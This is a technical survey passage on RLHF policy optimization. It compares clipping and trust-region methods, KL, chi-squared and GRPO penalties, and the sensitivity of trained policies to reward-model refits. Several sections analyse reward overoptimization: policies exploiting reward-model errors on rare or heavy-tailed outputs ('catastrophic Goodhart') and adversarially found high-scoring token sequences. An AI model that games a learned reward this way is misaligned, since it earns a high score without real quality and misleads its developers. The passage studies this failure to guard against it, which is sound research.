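DPPO still sets a gradient to zero, so a token that has moved too far stays there unless other gradients move it. The penalty of Yao and colleagues multiplies the gradient by 1 − (shift/threshold) when an update moves a token away from the old policy. The gradient therefore shrinks as the token approaches the threshold, then reverses beyond it and pulls the token back. But like DPPO's simplest rule, this penalty measures only the sampled token's shift, so both measure a shift of zero in the three-token example, where the sampled probability stays at 0.2.

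*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps clipping but computes a separate range for each token. It sets a limit on how far the whole distribution may diverge from the old policy, then finds the largest and smallest probabilities the sampled token could have within that limit. At either extreme, all other tokens keep their relative proportions, so each bound can be found by solving an equation with one unknown. If KL(old‖new) is limited to 0.1 nats, a token with probability 0.0001 may rise to about 0.096, and one with probability 0.99 may fall to about 0.87.

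This corrects a fault in fixed ranges. As Li and colleagues note, a token with probability 0.08 may rise by only 0.016 when h = 0.2. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would require h = 5, which would not limit a token with probability 0.8. Their method improved mathematics scores for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But a policy can keep the sampled token within its range and still exceed the divergence limit, even though every policy within that limit keeps the token within its range.

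*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) limits the average of (ρ − 1)² over a batch, so individual ratios can be large if most are near 1. For small changes, this average is about twice the KL divergence. The total variation distance, averaged over positions, is at most half the square root of this average, so an average of 0.04 limits the distance to 0.1. This is a stronger kind of limit than one on a single token because it covers the whole distribution. But it holds only for the true average, and a batch can easily miss the rare tokens that contribute most. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 adds about 0.1 to the true average but appears only about once in 100,000 samples. The paper reports average gains of up to 17% over clipping methods, with about half as many sampled answers.

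*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies these methods by which divergence they limit and how they estimate it. It describes both PPO and DPPO as limiting total variation, which PPO estimates from one sample and DPPO estimates by comparing the sampled token with all others combined. The variant that performed best in the paper's tests limits the sampled token's own contribution to the KL divergence, which is the token's probability under the old policy times the logarithm of its probability ratio.

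They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each method. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO with ordinary clipping averaged 27.7%, DPPO 39.0% and the best variant 41.5%. On four programming benchmarks, GRPO averaged 52.4%, DPPO 53.8% and the best variant 59.7%. These results are outside support for DPPO's advantage over clipping in mathematics, but its gain in programming was small and all the results come from one base model.

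A higher score doesn't imply a tighter limit. Under the best variant's rule, the probability of any token that starts below about 9% could rise to 1 without triggering the limit. The rule also allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Cai and colleagues apply a separate cap of 10 to the ratio in all their runs. The rule probably works well because it lets rare but useful tokens become more likely.

| Method | What it limits | Beyond the limit |
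|---|---|---|
| PPO | The sampled token's ratio | No gradient |
| Wang and colleagues | KL divergence over all actions | Pull back |
| DPPO | The change in the sampled token's probability, or in the 20 likeliest tokens as well | No gradient |
| Yao and colleagues | The change in the sampled token's probability | Pull back |
| BandPO | The sampled token's ratio, within a range that depends on its old probability | No gradient |
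| Ratio-variance penalty | The average squared deviation of ratios from 1 | Growing penalty |
| Best variant of Cai and colleagues | The sampled token's contribution to KL divergence | No gradient |

### Limits on the step and the response to reward

None of these limits bounds how strongly the policy responds to a change in the reward. Their thresholds don't depend on the size of the rewards, so even a tiny reward difference can move the policy to the threshold on one side or the other, as under a hard KL limit. Wang et al. and Cai et al. prove that their trust regions can guarantee improvement, but these guarantees, like TRPO's, hold only for one fixed reward.

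This happens easily in GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a group has four A answers and four B answers, and A's reward is higher by 0.001. The advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B, the same as if A's reward were higher by 1. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which only matters for even smaller differences.) With the learning rate of 0.1 from before, the policy ends at 61% A. If B's reward is higher by 0.001 instead, the policy ends at 39% A. A refitting loop that restarts from 50/50 each round would alternate between these two policies forever, however weak the feedback.

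Without this rescaling, plain gradient ascent responds smoothly to reward changes if the number of steps is fixed. At the same learning rate, a reward gap of 0.001 would move the policy from 50% to about 50.006% in nine steps. This smoothness comes from stopping early rather than from clipping, since the ratios stay far from the clipping limits. It disappears if developers train until the objective levels off. The Adam optimizer also largely removes it by dividing each gradient by its recent size. The standard PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues examined rescales the rewards as well.

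The ratio-variance method adjusts its penalty coefficient to hold the variance at a target, so it has the same problem as a controller that holds the KL divergence at a target.

A separate KL penalty with a fixed β and a fixed reference can provide the bound that clipping does not, if the rewards keep their original scale. Clipping then affects how training reaches the optimum. Many recent experiments omit this penalty. Cai and colleagues removed it from every method they compared, and the ratio-variance method also omits it.

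## Which changes in the reward count as small

For a fixed KL penalty, the bound tanh(s/(4β)) depends on the span s of the reward change over every output the reference policy could produce, including outputs nobody has sampled. Refitting the reward can change it far more on unsampled outputs than on the data used for the refit.

### Changes outside the data

The loss in a refit counts errors only on labelled answers, so two reward models that score those answers identically have the same loss, however they score other answers. Suppose a parameter w sets the bonus a reward model gives to answers that contain a table, and only one labelled answer in 10,000 contains one. If a refit changes w by 1, the average squared change in the scores of labelled answers is 0.0001. The loss therefore barely curves in the direction of w, so m in the convergence theorem is tiny and a single labelling mistake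 could move w a long way.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found a similar pattern in 25 neural reward models. The models were nearly equally accurate on data like their training data but disagreed on other data, especially when the underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. Training a policy against one of these reward models tended to increase the disagreement, because the policy became tuned to that particular model.

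### The threshold for a rare output

Suppose the reference gives some output with probability p, and the output's reward is higher than every other output's by g. By the Gibbs formula, its odds under the trained policy are

p/(1 − p) · exp(g/β).

The rare output has probability 1/2 when g = β·ln((1 − p)/p), which is very close to β·ln(1/p) for small p. When g is larger, the policy produces the rare output more often than all others combined. The same formula holds for a group of outputs with equal rewards if p is their total probability.

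| Reference probability p | Threshold at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.0014 |
| 10^−20 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0046 |
| 10^−130 | 30 | 15 | 0.03 |

A particular 20-token string has a probability of 10^−20 if each token had a 10% chance. The probability in the last row is roughly that of one particular 300-token answer at 1 nat per token. At Wolf and colleagues' value of β = 0.0001, a reward advantage of 0.03 is enough for that single answer to dominate the policy's output.

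With β = 0.05 and p = 10^−20, the rare output's share rises abruptly, from 1% at an advantage of 2.07 to 50% at 2.30 and 99% at 2.53. Testing small reward changes would not reveal the danger, because the covariance formula gives an initial response of only 2 × 10^−19 per unit of reward. Sampling from the reference wouldn't reveal it either. If a refit adds 2.3 to this output's reward, the reward change has a standard deviation of only 2.3 × 10^−10 under the reference, but the policy moves by 0.5 in total variation distance.

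*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ordinary data lead to such a takeover. Annotators compare n pairs of answers from the reference policy. The policy gives a safe answer worth ½ half the time, gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), and otherwise gives worthless answers. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, and the two candidate reward models differ only in which of these they score higher. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and then both models fit the data equally well.

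If the fit happens to pick the wrong model, the KL-penalized policy prefers the worthless rare answer to the safe one whenever β is below 1/(2·ln n). With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, it gives the worthless answer 69% of the time. If a later refit switched to the correct model, no reward would change on any answer in the original data, but the policy would move by 0.69. (The paper analyses direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In this example it produces the same Gibbs policy.)

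### Heavy-tailed rewards

The threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so the danger depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this using the distribution of rewards under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−tx). Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

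Their first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof moves a little probability very far into the upper tail.

For example, let the probability of a reward above x be 1/x³ for all x above 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a reward above x were exp(−x) instead, adding 15 in this way would require a KL divergence of about 15 nats, however high the threshold.

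Another of their theorems extends this to language models, where a policy picks tokens one at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the reward is the sum of an answer's light-tailed true utility and a heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the base model, but their utility is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

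The sensitivity bound has no meaning when the reward is heavy-tailed, because its constant describes how the optimum moves and there is no optimum. The normalizing constant Z of the Gibbs policy is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, and a heavy tail makes this average infinite at every β. The penalized objective then has no maximum, because a policy can always gain more reward for less divergence by moving further into the tail. A light tail doesn't always prevent this. Z is finite at every β for a normal distribution, but if the tail is exp(−x), it is finite only when β is above 1.

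When the tails are light, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility is also unbounded and independent of the error, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β falls toward zero. This result requires tails light enough for the optimum to exist at every β. They prove similar results for both heavy and light tails when a policy instead picks at random among answers whose reward exceeds a rising threshold.

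The reassuring result about utility and both results about selection by a threshold assume that the error is independent of utility, though the theorems about heavy-tailed rewards and KL divergence don't. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. In their counterexample, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At every level of utility, the error is light-tailed and zero on average. The highest rewards still come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for ever higher rewards brings the average utility back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why policies overoptimise reward models whose tails look light.

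### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models: one based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also approximately normal, but the chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

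Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. By the threshold above, it could dominate the policy's output only if β were below about 0.002. This is reassuring for the coefficients of 0.02 to 0.1 used in many of the examples so far, but less so for 0.0001.

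These tests are evidence against heavy tails in the range they covered. A sample of 16,000 texts provides little evidence about outputs with a probability of 10^−20, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and it adds heavy-tailed distortions artificially to study their effect. The theory of heavy tails still has gaps. For instance, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

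Kwa and colleagues also don't claim that training must end in catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem covers one family of high-scoring policies among many, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. But they consider the failure likely if developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to reach a target. Once the cap binds, a policy can make its exploits more extreme only if it reduces divergence elsewhere, by exploiting less often or giving up some answer quality. When the reward is already large, giving up quality reduces it by less, so utility falls.

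### Bounded rewards

The simplest remedy for heavy tails is to bound the reward. If every reward lies in a range of width R, the Gibbs policy exists at every β, and no reward change has a span above 2R. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a maximum text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are technically bounded already. But that bound may be too large to be useful.

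When β is small, bounding the range R barely limits the worst-case response, but it can keep very rare outputs from taking over, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, so an output with a reference probability of 10^−20 can reach at most 5 × 10^−12. At β = 0.02, the factor is 5 × 10^21, and the same output can take over. R has to stay below β·ln(1/p) to rule out a takeover by an output with reference probability p.

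Clipping can also make a harmless change in the reward affect the policy. Comparisons between answers determine only the differences between their scores, so a refit may add 0.5 to every score for a prompt. This change has span zero and doesn't affect the policy. But if developers clip scores at 1, an answer that scored 0.2 gains 0.5 while one that scored 0.9 gains only 0.1, and the span becomes 0.4. Subtracting the score of a fixed comparison answer before clipping avoids this.

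The bound must also apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward fails, because a policy can get close to the maximum with almost no divergence and no gain in utility.

Bounding rewards discards useful information when extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its profits were clipped, its reward would not reflect how far a gain or loss exceeded the limit. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. When a learned reward model gives an unfamiliar answer an extremely high score, the score is probably more often an error than a sign of exceptional quality, so clipping seems less harmful there.

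### Rewards divided by their standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits the influence of extreme rewards without clipping them. In a group of 16 answers, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. But the division also makes the policy as insensitive to reward scale as a hard KL limit does.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies at which GRPO comes to rest. They leave out clipping, which has no effect if the steps are small enough. For large groups, such a stationary policy π satisfies

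π(a)·[1 − (r(a) − r̄)/(βσ)] = q(a)

for every answer that it gives, where r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the reward under π. The coefficient β appears only in the product βσ. As the rewards become more alike, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens in proportion.

In the two-answer example, let A's reward be higher by g, and let the policy answer A with probability p.

1. The average reward is p·g above B's, so A's reward is (1 − p)·g above the average.
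2. The standard deviation is g·√(p(1 − p)).
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels g. With a 50/50 reference, the condition becomes √(p(1 − p)) = β(2p − 1)/2.
4. Squaring both sides and solving gives p = ½ + 1/(2√(1 + β²)).

Vojnovic and Yun give β = 0.04 as the default in a Hugging Face training library. At that value, p is about 0.9996 whether A's reward is higher by 1 or by a billionth, and about 0.0004 if B's reward is higher. These values agree with their general formula for two answers. Under an ordinary KL penalty with the same β, a reward gap of 0.001 in A's favor gives p = 0.506. In the two-answer refitting loop, if the policy reached GRPO's stationary point every round, p would alternate between 0.9996 and 0.0004, however weak the feedback.

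GRPO also computes its penalty unusually, using answers sampled from the old policy. Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy, this penalty has the same gradient as the KL divergence with the reference first. Without the division by σ, a gap of 0.001 under the same penalty again gives 50.6% A, so the reversed order doesn't cause the jump.

The formula also implies that the better answer gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its reference probability, as long as it isn't zero. At β = 0.04, this is 99.8%, even for an answer with a reference probability of 10^−20. In real training, limited sampling rather than the KL penalty would prevent this shift, because GRPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears in a group.

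Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 and the usual order of KL divergence. Each round's optimum is then a Gibbs policy, with β multiplied by the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards. If the policy starts at 50% success and β is 0.04, the odds of success after one round are exp(50) to 1. As in Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, the better answer gets almost all the probability when β is small, although the exact numbers differ.

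At larger β, the result can depend on where training starts. In Mroueh's recursion with β = 2 and a 50/50 reference, a policy that starts at 50% success settles at 76%, but one that starts above about 98.6% settles near 100%. Vojnovic and Yun also find that the solution may not be unique with this order of divergence. In a refitting loop that continues from the previous round's policy, the same reward could therefore lead to different policies.

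Mroueh's experiment suggests that training can stop far short of these fixed points. He trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for one pass over a set of grade-school math problems, with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, whereas the recursion predicts almost certain success on any question that the model initially solves even 1% of the time. The success rate quickly approached 100% on some questions and oscillated on others.

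Random noise in the scores can soften the jump at a tie by keeping σ away from zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and β = 0.04, a gap of 0.001 leads the policy to choose A about 51% of the time. Systematic differences, for example between wordings, protect the policy less, because training can remove them by settling on the best-scoring wording. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator can also soften the jump. Mroueh adds 0.00001 to the variance in his plots. For reward gaps well below 0.003, this added term dominates the denominator and the sensitivity constant is finite again, but it is about 2,000 at β = 0.04.

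Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation is a more effective remedy. Vojnovic and Yun show that the reward term is then the same as in ordinary RLHF, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G for groups of G answers. With the usual KL penalty as well, the optimum is again a Gibbs policy with a fixed coefficient.

### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared penalties address the rare outputs themselves. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π(a)/q(a) − 1)² under the reference, the same kind of quantity that the ratio-variance method limits for each update. Half of it, multiplied by β, roughly matches the KL penalty for small changes. The optimal policy is then

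π(a) = q(a)·[1 + (r(a) − λ)/β],

or zero where the bracket is negative, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now grows linearly with its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

With β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 2.3 raises the probability of an output from 10^−20 under the reference policy to one half under a KL penalty. Under the chi-squared penalty, the same advantage raises it to only 4.7 × 10^−19, and reaching one half would require an advantage of about 2.5 × 10^18.

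The chi-squared penalty also affects which reward changes count as small. Let the reward change by u, and let D be the resulting change in the ratio π(a)/q(a). All averages below are under the reference.

1. The penalty makes the objective curve downward with strength β in these ratios. Comparing the two optima gives β·average(D²) ≤ average(u·D).
2. Since D averages zero, subtracting the mean from u makes no difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of u times the square root of average(D²).
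3. The square root of average(D²) is therefore at most (standard deviation of u)/β. Total variation distance is half the average size of D, so it is at most (standard deviation of u)/(2β).

This bound is never larger than s/(4β), and it is far smaller for changes confined to rare outputs. In the example above, the policy can move by at most 2.3 × 10^−9, compared with 0.5 under the KL penalty. Developers can also estimate the standard deviation from samples of the reference policy, which they can't do for the span. If the reward is unbounded, the estimate could still miss an enormous change on an unsampled output.

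Huang, Zhan and colleagues combine chi-squared and KL penalties. They prove that, for rewards between 0 and R, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + R/β, up to a constant. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21, ignoring the constant, and 485 million. In their example with 10,000 comparisons, a policy trained with a chi-squared penalty alone would give the worthless answer 0.06% of the time instead of 69%. They also prove that chi-squared divergence limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's answers than on the reference's.

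Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty from a different starting point. They assume only that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation c under the base policy, so the two may differ by any amount on outputs that the base policy rarely gives. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c)·[learned gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²)],

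where χ² is the divergence from the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a policy needs a learned gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. The guarantee covers errors on rare outputs, but developers need to know the correlation to choose the right penalty.

Their experiments support chi-squared penalties only weakly for language models. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the learned reward. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without any penalty. The 0.13 gap between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. The gap is probably small partly because training rarely samples the outputs on which the two penalties disagree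 most. With the best version of each penalty, chi-squared did better in three of the four other environments, including a simulation of blood-sugar control.

Chi-squared penalties also become very large for long answers. If a policy makes 300 independent word choices and the probability of the formal word rises from 50% to 60% in each, the KL divergence over the whole answer is about 6 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 129,000. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.3 units of reward and the chi-squared penalty is more than 3,000. Applying the chi-squared penalty to each token separately would avoid this growth, but the bound would then hold only for each token's distribution, and small shifts could again add up over the answer.

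## What smoothness costs in optimization power

A policy that changes gradually with the reward can't switch completely to the better answer as soon as that answer earns more reward. Near a tie, it still gives the worse answer part of the time and loses the difference in reward each time. Every sensitivity bound therefore loses some reward, whichever method provides it.

### The minimum loss with two answers

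In this section, the sensitivity constant L is the most the policy can shift, in total variation distance, per unit of the largest change in any one reward. A KL penalty has L = 1/(2β), twice its constant when the reward change is measured by its span. Any rule that turns two rewards into a policy with sensitivity constant L loses at least 1/(8L) in expected reward in some situation.

1. Let A's reward be g/2 and B's −g/2, and let p be the probability of A. Compared with always answering A, the policy loses g·(1 − p).
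2. Swap the two rewards, and let p′ be the new probability of A. B is now the better answer, and the policy loses g·p′.
3. The swap changes each reward by g, so p − p′ is at most L·g. The two losses therefore add up to at least g·(1 − L·g).
4. This lower bound is largest at g = 1/(2L), where it equals 1/(4L). At least one of the two losses is then 1/(8L) or more.

A straight line achieves this minimum. If the policy answers A with probability ½ + L·gap/2, cut off at 0 and 1, it loses the most at a gap of 1/(2L), where it answers A 75% of the time and loses exactly 1/(8L). With a 50/50 reference, the chi-squared penalty produces this line.

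For a KL penalty, the minimum worst-case loss, 1/(8L), is 0.25β. With a 50/50 reference, the policy's worst loss is 0.28β, only slightly above that minimum, and occurs at a gap of about 1.28β. At β = 0.1, the worst loss is 0.028, at a gap of 0.13. The KL-penalized policy differs more from the best possible rule at larger gaps. With the same L, the straight-line rule always chooses A once the gap reaches 0.2, while the KL-penalized policy still loses 0.024 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.003 at a gap of 0.5.

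The two-answer refitting loop converges under a KL penalty if β exceeds c/2, where c is the strength of the feedback. At that threshold, the penalty can reduce reward by up to 0.14·c. Any rule that shrinks every difference between policies from one round to the next needs an L below 1/c, so its worst-case loss is at least c/8. The loss occurs on other prompts that share the same β and have one answer that is slightly better. The policy loses nothing on the looping prompt itself, because both answers deserve the same score.

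### The price with many options

With more options, the policy can lose probability to many inferior ones at once. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) studies how this affects the trade-off, requiring that a rule's expected reward always be within δ of the best of d options. The exponential rule, which is the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference, achieves this with β = δ/ln d.

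The paper first measures the policy's movement by KL divergence and proves that every such rule needs a constant greater than (ln d − 2)/(4δ).

1. Start with d equal rewards. A rule that treats the options alike picks each with probability 1/d. (Averaging any rule over all relabellings of the options makes it treat them alike, without making it worse.)
2. Raise one reward by 2δ. To stay within δ of the best, the rule must now pick that option at least half the time.
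3. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is then at least ½·ln d − 1. Dividing by the reward change of 2δ gives the result.

The exponential rule's constant is below 2·ln(d)/δ, so no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For a million options, the lower bound is 3.0/δ and the exponential rule's guarantee is 27.6/δ. Both results also hold for higher-order Rényi divergences, which range from KL divergence to the largest log-ratio between two probabilities, and for reward changes measured by their largest entry, Euclidean length or any other p-norm.

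Epasto and colleagues credit the guarantee for the exponential rule to McSherry and Talwar, who proposed the rule for differential privacy. In that setting, an algorithm picks an option based on many people's data, and the choice should reveal little about any one person. To ensure this, it is enough that changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. The Gibbs policy meets this condition because a reward change of span s multiplies or divides each of its probabilities by at most exp(s/β).

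When policy changes are measured in total variation distance, raising one reward can move the policy by at most 1, however many options there are. The minimum loss still grows with ln d, where d is the number of options, if many rewards can change together. The proof starts with two options and repeatedly squares the number of options. Take two separate choices with d options each, treat every pair as a single option, and let its reward be the sum of the two rewards. If every rule with constant L loses at least δ on d options, then every rule with constant L loses at least 2δ on the d² pairs, because an adversary can cause a loss on both choices at once. The minimum loss is 1/(8L) for 2 options, so it is 2/(8L) for 4 options, 4/(8L) for 16, and log₂(d)/(8L) for any d reached by repeatedly squaring 2.

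The exponential rule's worst-case loss has an exact formula, which allows a comparison. In the worst case, one option is ahead of all the others by the same amount, and the loss is v·β, where v solves v·exp(v) = (d − 1)/e.

| Options | Minimum worst loss for any rule with L = 1/(2β) | Worst loss of the exponential rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25β | 0.28β |
| 4 | 0.5β | 0.60β |
| 16 | 1β | 1.4β |
| 256 | 2β | 3.3β |
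| 65,536 | 4β | 8.0β |

With 65,536 options, the exponential rule could lose up to about twice as much optimization power as necessary. The actual ratio may be smaller, because the lower bound may not be tight.

### A rule that ignores clearly worse options

Epasto and colleagues also construct a piecewise linear rule that beats the exponential one under some distances. They define it with matrices, but it amounts to drawing a threshold at random between the best reward and δ below it, then choosing at random among the options whose rewards reach the threshold. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and δ = 0.4, the rule picks the three options 54%, 29% and 17% of the time.

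This rule never picks an option that is more than δ worse than the best. The exponential rule has no such guarantee because it gives every option some probability, and no rule with a finite constant for KL divergence can have one. If the best option changes and the old one falls more than δ behind, a rule with this guarantee must give the old option zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite.

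For total variation distance, the piecewise linear rule has a constant of order 1/δ if the reward change is measured by a p-norm with finite p, which adds up the changes over all options. The exponential rule's constant still grows with ln d. Based on the proven constants, the piecewise linear rule has an advantage only above about 3,000 options with p = 1 and about 160,000 with p = 2.

The piecewise linear rule loses its advantage if the reward change is measured by its largest entry, because the lower bound of order ln(d)/δ then applies to every rule. The largest entry is the appropriate measure for refitting a reward model, since a refit can change an enormous number of rewards at once. For example, if a refit adds 0.1 to the reward of every answer with a bulleted list, and 10^100 answers contain one, the Euclidean length of the change is 10^49. A bound proportional to that length does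 not constrain the policy. The piecewise linear rule could be useful for choosing among a few thousand fixed options when only a few of their rewards change, but it offers little help with open-ended text.

Another of their theorems explains why methods that ignore the scale of the reward have no sensitivity constant. Suppose a rule must always earn at least 90% of the best available reward, even when all rewards are tiny. With rewards of 0.001 for A and 0.0001 for B, it has to answer A at least 89% of the time, and if the rewards are swapped, at most 11%. Changing each reward by 0.0009 therefore moves the probability of A by 0.78, and shrinking both rewards makes the ratio of policy change to reward change arbitrarily large. Developers who want smoothness have to accept a loss fixed in units of reward rather than as a percentage of the best available reward.

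### The price of rare outputs

In these theorems all options start out equally likely, but a language model's reference policy makes some answers far more likely than others. With a KL penalty, the possible loss in reward depends on how unlikely the best output is under the reference policy, rather than on the number of options. If the reference policy assigns probability p to an output, the Gibbs policy's expected reward is at most β·ln(1/p) below that output's reward.

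The proof compares the Gibbs policy with one that always gives this output. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), so its penalized reward is the output's reward minus β·ln(1/p). The Gibbs policy has the highest penalized reward of any policy, and its actual reward is at least as high as its penalized reward, so its actual reward is at most β·ln(1/p) below the output's reward. With d equally likely outputs, p is 1/d and the bound becomes β·ln d, as for the exponential rule.

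For an output that the reference gives once in a million samples, the loss is at most 13.8β, and the exact worst case is 10.5β. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst-case loss is small at β = 0.01, about 0.1. At β = 0.1 it is about 1, so the policy could miss nearly all of the available reward.

The threshold for a takeover by a rare output gives a more direct measure of the trade-off. An output with a reward lead of g over everything else gets half the probability only if β is at most g/ln((1 − p)/p). The constant for the span then has to be at least

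ln((1 − p)/p)/(4g).

| Reference probability | Largest β, lead of 1 | Span constant | Largest β, lead of 0.1 | Span constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.046 | 5.5 |
| 10^−6 | 0.072 | 3.5 | 0.0072 | 35 |
| 10^−30 | 0.0145 | 17 | 0.00145 | 170 |
| 10^−130 | 0.0033 | 75 | 0.00033 | 750 |

A probability of 10^−30 is realistic for a language model. The reference has that chance of completing a 30-step solution if it gets each step right 10% of the time. Doubling the number of such steps doubles the required sensitivity, which grows with the logarithm of the output's rarity. The required sensitivity is also inversely proportional to the lead, so it is especially high for a rare output that is only modestly better. Multiplying all rewards by ten would increase the lead, but it would also make a refit's reward changes ten times as large.

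A different penalty wouldn't remove this loss of optimization power for a policy that has to find the best of very many outputs. The lower bound for total variation distance implies that any rule that always comes within 0.5 of the best of 10^30 options needs a span constant of at least 8. The exponential rule needs about 32 for the same guarantee.

Resetting the reference after each round doesn't avoid the trade-off between smoothness and optimization power either. At β = 0.1, seven exact rounds are enough to give half the probability to an output that started at 10^−30 with a reward lead of 1. The sensitivity constant over those rounds is 17.5, almost the same as for a single round with β = 0.0145.

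A better reference policy reduces the loss of optimization power. If developers first train the model on demonstrations until the same output has a probability of one in a thousand, β can be as high as 0.14 and the span constant falls to 1.7. Most of the optimization toward that output then comes from the demonstrations, so less has to come from the reward.

### Retraining when the policy changes its environment

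*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies what a learner gives up for stability in multi-step tasks where the deployed policy changes both the rewards and how one state leads to the next. A news recommender, for instance, can change its readers' tastes. In each round, the learner deploys the best policy for the environment that its last policy produced.

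They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. The learner maximizes the reward minus λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries. This penalty favours policies that spread their visits evenly, and λ sets its strength, as β does for a KL penalty.

Let ε_r be the sensitivity of the rewards to the occupancy measure and ε_p that of the transitions, and let S be the number of states. Retraining converges to a stable policy if

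λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

For 10 states, γ = 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed transitions, the threshold is about 76,000. With four actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty this strong makes the reward almost irrelevant. The rewards move the occupancy measure, whose entries add up to 10, by at most 0.00008 from the one that minimizes the penalty. If the transitions also have a sensitivity of 0.01, the threshold rises to about 2 million.

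In this example, any λ above 0.01 is enough for convergence, but the theorem's general threshold is more than 7 million times as high. With fixed transitions, the learner's optimum is the feasible occupancy measure closest to the rewards divided by λ, so moving the rewards by a distance d moves the optimum by at most d/λ. Each round therefore multiplies distances by at most 0.01/λ, which is less than 1 whenever λ is above 0.01.

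The general theorem has to cover policies that change the transitions, and therefore which occupancy measures are possible, so the closest-point argument no longer works. Mandal and colleagues instead translate each round into a dual problem, which has one variable for each state, and then translate the result back. Each translation adds factors of S and 1/(1 − γ) to the threshold.

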